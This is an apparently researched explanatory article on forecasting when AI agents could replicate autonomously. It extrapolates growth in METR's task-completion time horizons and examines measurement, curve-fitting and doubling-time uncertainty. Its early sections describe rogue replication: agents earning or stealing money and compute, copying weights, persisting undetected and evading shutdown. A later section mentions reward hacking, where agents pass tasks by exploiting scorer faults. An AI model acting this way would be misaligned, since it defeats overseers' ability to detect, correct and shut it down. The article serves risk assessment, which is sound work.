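# Forecasting when AI agents could replicate on their own from the growth in the length of tasks they complete

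## What is being forecast, and the steps of the argument

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, write and execute code, and pay for things. Since 2023 researchers have tried to estimate when such agents could replicate on their own, that is, obtain resources, run copies of themselves on new computers and keep those copies running without human help. One way to do this is to track the length of the tasks agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, and extrapolate its growth to the length at which replication looks feasible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, devised the measure and uses it this way when it assesses new models.

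The concern is what could happen after an agent first copies itself. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) argued in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that once a system can spread outside human control, it is hard to predict the limits of what it might do. An evaluator would have to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of them spending their earnings on more copies or on improving themselves.

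### Agents, weights and the four things a replicating agent must do

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through many-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. To run a model as an agent, a program called a scaffold sends it a goal and a list of available actions. The model replies with an action, and the scaffold executes it and sends back the result along with the history so far, so that the model can choose the next action.

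Copying an agent therefore means copying its scaffold and its model's weights. The scaffold is ordinary code and usually small. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often a very large set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

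The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there.

Computing power usually costs money, so the agent has to earn money, or steal either money or computing power. Kinniment and colleagues had freelance work and cybercrime in mind. To rent servers honestly, the agent may also have to open accounts and pass the identity checks that financial services require.

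The difficulty of getting the weights depends almost entirely on who holds them. An agent can download the weights of an open-weight model, but somebody has to steal a closed model's weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this theft out of their definition because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak.

Getting the copy running takes engineering work, since a large model may not fit on one chip. Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher who sketched a danger threshold in *Autonomous replication and adaptation* (2023), proposed a test in which the agent must spread a 30-billion-parameter model across eight graphics processors without using any library that automates the work.

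Persistence is the least neatly defined of the four because it covers many kinds of problems. Servers reboot, bills fall due, websites change their captchas, and people notice odd traffic. Wijk wanted a replicating agent to cope with roughly a year's changes to the online world, such as a service closing or a few banks tightening their verification. As UK AISI points out, an agent outside the laboratory must also do all of this in sequence while staying undetected, so one that excels at earning money will still fail if it cannot keep a server running.

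The forecast is about when agents will be able to replicate on their own. Task length provides little evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. But the ability could be dangerous even if they wouldn't. METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing models, noted that the danger does not depend on a system escaping or developing harmful goals by itself, because a person could steal the weights and instruct the model to do the rest.

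### One copy or a surviving population

People use "self-replication" for two achievements that could be years apart. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports the first, in which a system makes a working copy of itself in a laboratory. One can reasonably say that this has already happened. Most of the concern is about the second, a fleet of agents outside human control. The same paper treats copying as one essential step toward such a fleet.

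METR calls the larger threat rogue replication, which its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max defined as AI systems having the ability to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. This is much harder than replicating in a laboratory, where a copy has to work only once, on hardware that a researcher supplied. For a population to last, copies have to earn more than they cost to run, and each must on average set up more than one successor before someone shuts it down. Below that rate the population shrinks, even if each copy installs the next reliably. Cloud providers, fraud teams and police would all be trying to push it below that rate.

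Wijk's threshold is between the two. He would test whether an agent can go from one copy to a few, and assume that if it can, it can also go from a few to many. The agent need only be plausibly resilient to opposition, and evaluators give it favourable conditions where a real test would be unsafe or impractical. He made these concessions because a laboratory cannot directly test whether a system would avoid shutdown in practice. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that, for the most dangerous properties of AI in general, responsible research may never be able to produce evidence that transfers well to the real world.

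Most disagreements about dates arise because people have different ones of these achievements in mind. METR compares its projections with the demanding one, rogue replication.

### The time horizon

Forecasters extrapolate the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Suppose a competent web developer needs two hours to build an online order form for a bakery. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has a roughly even chance of completing a job of that length. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, will be shorter.

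The human in the definition is skilled but new to the job. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, suggests picturing a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the bakery's website would be quicker. METR derives the horizon from agents' success rates on tasks that are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has timed people doing most of these tasks.

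An agent's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, expressed as the time those tasks take a person. It is often misread as the length of time the agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and an agent that sorts incoming email for a month could still have a horizon of a few minutes.

Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split the work. A long task in METR's sense is one where later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed, such as debugging a complicated system in which every fix exposes a new fault. This distinction greatly affects the time horizon an agent would need to replicate, because keeping a rented server running for a year could be a year-long task or the same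 twenty-minute chore every week.

### Why evaluators left the checklist behind

The first attempts to measure replication ability were more direct. Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents twelve tasks, including setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server, and writing a script to restart the agent after its server reboots. A human graded each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete. The tasks were meant to be easier than real replication, so an agent that failed most of them was presumably some way from being able to replicate.

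The checklist could not be used to estimate how far away autonomous replication was. Its designers had deliberately picked tasks with different kinds of obstacles, so that the scores would not all jump together when one skill improved, and the tasks did not form a scale from easiest to hardest. The designers also knew of no evidence that performance on tests like theirs improves continuously as models grow. They said that their evaluation had crucial limitations for forecasting, and that future work should look for tasks where performance does improve continuously.

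METR's 2024 protocol called for a continuous, evenly spaced score in place of a single indicator or threshold, so that evaluators could extrapolate it and say how much safety margin remained. Human time was a convenient scale because evaluators can measure it fairly objectively and compare the price of human work with the price of running a model. There was also a theoretical reason to expect task length to track difficulty. If agents fail mainly because small errors accumulate, they should fail more often on longer tasks. METR was not especially attached to the choice, and conceded in the same document that human hours are "not a great metric" of difficulty for models or of dangerous ability.

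The move gave evaluators a number they could extrapolate, but it removed the direct connection to replication. METR acknowledged that the tasks in its 2024 suite were not closely tied to particular threats, and described them as measuring something more like the ability to do engineering and research at a professional level. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication outside human control among the dangerous actions that make such measurement worthwhile, but the dates in their paper are for month-long software tasks. Getting from those dates to a date for replication takes further steps that the paper does not provide.

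### Five links

The arithmetic is short. Call today's longest horizon H₀ and the doubling time d. Call the replication threshold H*: the horizon at which the forecaster assumes replication becomes feasible. Then

waiting time = d × log₂(H* / H₀).

With invented figures, a horizon of 10 hours, a threshold of 160 hours and a doubling time of six months give four doublings, or two years. For that answer to mean anything, five claims have to hold:

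1. The measured horizon is correct.
2. Its growth continues at the assumed rate.
3. Replication corresponds to some horizon.
4. Success at even odds converts into enough reliability.
5. Skill on benchmark tasks carries over to a hostile world.

How much each claim matters depends on what the forecast is for. METR's November 2025 projection was meant to rule out danger in the following months, so METR deliberately used an aggressive extrapolation and checked whether even that level of capability would be enough for rogue replication. A forecast date that is too early doesn't weaken this kind of argument, but one that is too late could invalidate it. Someone who wants the most likely date has to care about both errors.

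Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the horizon, even a large error in measuring the horizon shifts the forecast date fairly little. If the true horizon in the example is a quarter of the measured one, the forecast is two doublings, or one year, too early. The error can cancel if whoever set the threshold overestimated the time the work takes by the same factor. This could happen because METR thinks its human timings are probably too long, since the people it hired had less context than professionals doing the same work in their ordinary jobs.

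An error in the growth rate is worse, because it multiplies the whole wait. The two-year wait would shrink to one year if the doubling time were three months, and grow to four if it were a year. The error in the forecast date is larger when the threshold is further away. If growth stalls below the threshold, there is no date to forecast. A sudden algorithmic advance could bring the date forward, but we can't estimate by how much from the past trend.

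Like an error in the measurement, an error in the threshold affects the forecast date only logarithmically. A more serious problem is that there may be no task length at which agents become able to replicate. Earning money, installing a model and hiding from investigators are different skills, and an agent with a very long horizon in software could still be unable to open a bank account. If replication consists mostly of short chores, task length may not be the obstacle. The formula would then still produce a date, but not one that predicts when agents could replicate.

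Requiring higher reliability generally pushes the forecast date back. An agent that must complete ten independent steps, with a 50% chance of passing each and no retries, succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. METR's 2024 protocol similarly notes that an agent that completes routine tasks a tenth of the time is extremely unlikely to complete a task that chains dozens of them together. If survival requires the 95% horizon, for example, a forecast based on the 50% horizon is too early by the number of doublings between the two. Agents that notice their mistakes and try again need less reliability per step, and a population can survive losing some of its members, so the delay is shorter than multiplying the step probabilities suggests, though it is hard to say by how much.

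Benchmark tasks differ from real-world ones in that they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. If real conditions shorten the effective horizon by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later by a fixed number of doubling times, and the trend remains a usable guide. If defenders improve as agents do, the factor grows, and the date can keep moving later even while benchmark results improve as predicted. METR treated benchmark scores as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents have rarely done as well in the real world as on benchmarks. This is reasonable as long as that pattern holds, but an agent that did better in the real world than on the tests, perhaps because it found an easier route than any the testers had imagined, would arrive earlier than forecast.

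## How the length of tasks agents can complete is measured

METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results that predicts success from how long each task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a chosen success rate. This method is most reliable for tasks of a few minutes to a few hours and least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most to a forecast about replication.

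### Choosing the tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues built the first version of the suite with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, from HCAST, take a person from about a minute to about thirty hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

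One nine-minute task in the suite is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trades run thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. Kwa and colleagues think a task must take at least about an hour before it could reasonably count as an economically valuable project in its own right.

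Every task is self-contained. The person or agent gets written instructions and any files needed, and a program scores the result. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run each agent more than a thousand times, but it rules out work that a program can't score.

METR measures the length of a task by paying contractors to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow worker than the ordinary average is. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes.

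Only successful attempts count toward the mean time, and people often fail these tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of tasks have lengths estimated this way in version 1.1 of the suite, which METR released in early 2026. The estimates are concentrated in the collections of longer tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts measured lengths for 96 of the 162 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so about two in five have only an estimate.

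### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six to eight independent times on each task in the main suite. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with keyword searches, language models that read the transcripts, and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and count any pass obtained by cheating as a failure. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, though in theory the runs themselves need only about a day.

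### The curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer, with length on a logarithmic scale:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the human time for the task. The other two symbols, h and β, are numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use when rewritten in terms of odds:

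p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Take an invented agent that passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds are four to one, even, and one to four. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 goes through all three points, and it predicts odds of two to one, or 67%, on a one-hour task. The horizon at any success rate q is

t_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 0.8, this gives an 80% horizon of 2 hours × 1/4, or 30 minutes. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, it would be one hour. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope a little under 0.9.

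METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that come in large families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refits the curve. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but it does not include any error in the human times.

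The formula is not based on a theory of why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted the same curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes it as a convenient form and not a claim about how a model's reasoning degrades. A different curve, in which the success rate decays exponentially with the time a human needs, gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

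The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not really a separate measurement from the 50% one, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can go down.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A 50% chance on two-hour tasks is an average over tasks the agent always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks it completes only some of the time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

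Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, across the data, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures if each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve predicts. The actual figure is 83%. So an agent's failures depend heavily on the particular task, and retrying helps mainly on tasks where its results are mixed.

### Versions of the suite, and saturation

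Version 1.1 enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 in the earlier version.

The same models have different measured horizons on the new suite than on the old one. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

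| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Most of these changes are within the earlier intervals, and METR attributes them mainly to the different tasks and to chance. Switching to new software for running the agents accounted for a smaller part. When METR ran the old tasks on both systems, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

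By February 2026, the larger suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to find the length at which an agent fails half the time, since that requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally.

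When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so beyond that length the curve depends on the formula and not on any results.

METR responded by adding longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published results from the new suite, version 2, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include some more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Adding longer tasks lets the suite measure longer time horizons, but it makes the human times harder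 to establish. Timing several people on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and METR already relied on estimates for 26 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. The version 2 horizons probably depend even more on estimates of how long people would take.

It is also somewhat unclear what human time measures for tasks this long. Cotra points out that a month-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging, divides fairly well into pieces that different people can do in parallel. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that can handle 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggests measuring difficulty by the calendar time a whole team would need. On that measure, a replication threshold of several months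 of one person's work could be much closer than it looks.

### How much depends on the fitting method

As the suite saturated, METR's results also became more sensitive to how it fitted the curve. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, a common technique called regularization. METR had set the penalty too high, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong agent, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake made its horizon too long. Weak agents' horizons tended to be too short.

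Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured at that point, was 11 hours and 59 minutes, so the earlier one was at most about 15 hours. This change is small compared with the confidence interval, but the mistake affected strong and weak models in opposite directions, which can distort a trend.

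The correction prompted METR to publish a note by Alexander Barry on what else in the analysis could change the results. One problem he found involves the easiest tasks. For the invented agent above, the curve predicts about one failure in 7,200 attempts at a one-second task, but real agents fail more often than that. Each such failure is so improbable under a steep curve that the fitting procedure produces a flatter one, which again lengthens the 50% horizon.

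Barry tested the effect by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this performance is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

He also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and the 50% estimates were mostly lower than METR's. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used the same slope for every agent, which suggests that the data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each.

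The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and often leaves the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on the handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

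Analysts disagree more about the 80% horizon. Most of Barry's alternatives raised it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. He says tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, while METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Accounting for this variation shortens the horizon because hard tasks lower it more than easy ones raise it. Moss and Barry estimate different quantities, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a forecaster who needs an 80% horizon has to decide which quantity is relevant. But Moss finds that his correction changes forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the whole trend without changing how fast it rises.

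### Errors in the human times

Each task's human time is very rough, but the standard analysis treats it as exact. Barry used tasks that several people had completed to estimate that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four.

Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of agents near the top of the suite, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too long by chance. Barry tried to measure the bias by adding more noise to the data, watching how the horizon moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. He puts little weight on the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours, a cruder check, lowered recent horizons by only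 10 to 15%.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. A contractor who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed longer than that to finish it, but the mean leaves out the attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Nobody has yet combined all of these corrections, so it is unclear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall.

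The result also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The agents' results on those fixes were consistent with their measured horizons when task length was based on the contractors' times. A horizon of ten contractor-hours could therefore correspond to an hour or two of work for someone who knows the code well. If a forecaster sets a replication threshold by asking experienced engineers how long the work would take them, then compares it with a horizon in contractor time, the forecast date will be too early by several doublings of the horizon.

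ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the entire calculation. Random uncertainty mattered little, widening the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. A systematic error would matter much more, because if all the times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

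If METR's contractors take twice as long as they should on every task, every measured horizon doubles. The ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same, so the doubling time, which depends only on that ratio, does too.

An error that varies with task length would not cancel in this way. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and horizons would be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

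### Whether difficulty rises evenly with human time

Every tenfold increase in horizon looks the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether each one represents the same improvement. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from who answered what correctly. They applied it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take.

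Plotted against the time tasks take a person, their difficulty for an AI rises in nearly a straight line over most of the range. But the line is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

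This matters mostly for the historical record, because the new method greatly changes only the horizons of GPT-4-era models, which range from 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their scores for each model's general ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where its units of human time are misleading.

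The flat stretch is a bigger problem for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than thirty hours to continue the straight line. If there is another flat stretch between the current frontier and the replication threshold, agents will cross it quickly, and the forecast date will be too late. A steep stretch would make the forecast date too early. METR could detect either only after building tasks of that length and testing agents on them.

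### The level and the growth rate

Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. Errors that shift every horizon by the same factor leave the growth rate unchanged, and reanalyses that moved horizons by 30% or more, or even tenfold, had little effect on the trend. The choice of tasks does affect it, though. Version 1.1 lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

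Most of the disputes about levels matter little for estimating how fast agents are improving, but they matter for forecasting when agents will reach a threshold. Such a forecast starts from the current horizon, and if the threshold is close, an error in that horizon can change the wait by a large fraction. If the threshold is four times the current horizon and the horizon doubles every four months, the forecast is eight months. But if the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, and the threshold isn't off by the same factor, the real wait could be anywhere from three to thirteen months. The uncertainty is greater for a model near the top of a saturated suite. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings.

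## How the growth rate is estimated and carried forward

METR plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The horizon axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The slope gives the doubling time, and the forecast is the date when the line reaches the replication threshold.

### From a fitted line to a date

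Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. In base-two logarithms the line is

log₂ h(t) = a + t / d

Here h(t) is the horizon of a frontier model released t months after some starting date, and a sets the height of the line. When t grows by d months, the right-hand side grows by one, which means that h has doubled, so d is the doubling time. Writing the equation once for today's horizon H₀ and once for the threshold H*, then subtracting, gives the waiting time:

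months to threshold = d × log₂(H* / H₀)

A threshold of 20 hours is 7.4 times a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, or 2.9 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 20 months at seven months per doubling, or about 12 months at four months per doubling.

A forecaster can set H₀ to the fitted line's value today or to the latest model's horizon. If the latest model is 50% above the line, starting from its horizon brings the forecast date forward by about four months at a seven-month doubling time, which is right only if the lead is real and later models keep it. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement, but developers run their strongest models internally before that, so an internal model would probably cross the threshold earlier than the line indicates.

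In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They gave an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they used for the example. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, while a starting horizon half as long would add only 0.6 years.

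### Which years to include

Kwa and colleagues began with nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024, and found a doubling time of about six months. Only two of the models were from 2023, and without them the doubling time was about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they wrote the suite's shortest tasks to measure models going back to GPT-2, from 2019. When they extended the newer models' trend line backwards, it passed close to the older models, which made a doubling time of seven months look stable.

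METR repeated the calculation in January 2026 with more recent models and both versions of the suite. The last column below shows each result applied to the example above.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time in days | Wait from 2 h 42 min to 20 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.0 | 196 (162–223) | 19 months |
| Since 2019 | 1.1, with 1.0 figures for models before 2023 | 197 | 19 months |
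| Since 2023 | 1.0 | 165 (129–211) | 16 months |
| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 130.8 (107–161) | 12 months |
| Since 2024 | 1.0 | 109 | 10 months |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 | 8 months |

With version 1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half, a far larger change than any ErnestScribbler got by varying the human times.

A long window averages over periods that may have had different growth rates, while a short one rests on a handful of models, so neither is clearly better. METR gave no interval for its estimates since 2024. Analysts using the same suite disagree even about a single year. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models, whereas ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024, 135 days in the first part of 2025 and 210 days historically. Both analyses show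 growth getting faster, but they differ on when and by how much.

Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons are unusually easy to double between 2 and 30 minutes, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up. The best models crossed most of that range after GPT-4 and before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. A trend that starts in 2023 or 2024 therefore includes several of these easy doublings. This can't be the whole explanation, since horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes.

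The growth rate also depends on which tasks are used. METR thinks the new tasks in version 1.1 come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that version measures a slightly different trend. Kwa and colleagues got a much shorter doubling time, around 70 days, from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes. They distrust this result because the people who estimated how long those fixes take underestimated the easiest ones most. This made the measured horizons of weak models too short, and so the measured growth too fast.

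In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, using the new version 2 of the suite. At that rate the wait in the example is about ten months. The estimate is shorter than the 4.3 months METR reported in January for models since 2023, but it is better evidence that fast growth has continued than that it has sped up. It falls inside January's interval of 107 to 161 days and is longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024. The new tasks or a different set of models could also account for the whole difference from January.

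The choice of which years to fit matters much more the further ahead the trend is extended. Using the full trend, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Using only the trend for 2024 and early 2025, which was based on six models, they put a 50% probability on a date in 2027 or early 2028.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off

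All of these estimates assume that the doubling time stays constant throughout the window and afterwards. METR defends this assumption on the grounds that, for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fit the horizons much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

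There is also a mathematical problem with fitting a logistic curve too early. The curve is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the date at which the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and r is the early growth rate. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly K × e^(r(t − m)), an ordinary exponential. If you double K and move m later by one early doubling time, this early part stays the same. Measurements from the early part therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 200, and a little noise can change the fitted ceiling enormously.

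*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless argues that a plateau is plausible. It refits the results from Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper with an S-shaped curve, an exponential, and a flexible curve built from joined polynomials. Its conclusion is a fair objection to treating the exponential as established, but the longest horizon in the data was about an hour. Within a year of the 2025 paper, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons may still level off, but if they do, it will be at a much higher level than any in the 2025 data.

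The argument for faster-than-exponential growth rests partly on how the horizon is defined. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to complete every task a human expert can, at some success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential. A forecaster can't infer from this when growth would start to outpace an exponential.

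To see how much the bend would matter, suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the doubling time. Eight doublings take 23 months instead of 32. Infinitely many take 40 months, because the times shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. The choice of curve therefore hardly matters if the threshold is close, but it can matter more than anything else in the calculation if the threshold is many doublings away.

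Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth is faster than exponential whenever a quantity's rate of increase rises more than in proportion to its size. For example, if the nth doubling of the time horizon took 4/n months (4 months, then 2, then 1⅓), growth would keep accelerating, but the total time would have no limit, so the horizon would be finite at every date. The paper also argues that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for studying explosive growth, since they can become infinite without other measures of intelligence doing so. Forecasters who see horizons rise sharply should therefore be slow to conclude that every ability needed for replication has done the same.

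*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon that has already proved too high. According to a reply to tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. The post, from August 2025, reported METR's measurement of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026. This is evidence against that curve, but weaker evidence against a later bend in the trend, which could have a specific cause.

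### Whether AI research by AI is speeding up the trend

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that AI would probably do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon.

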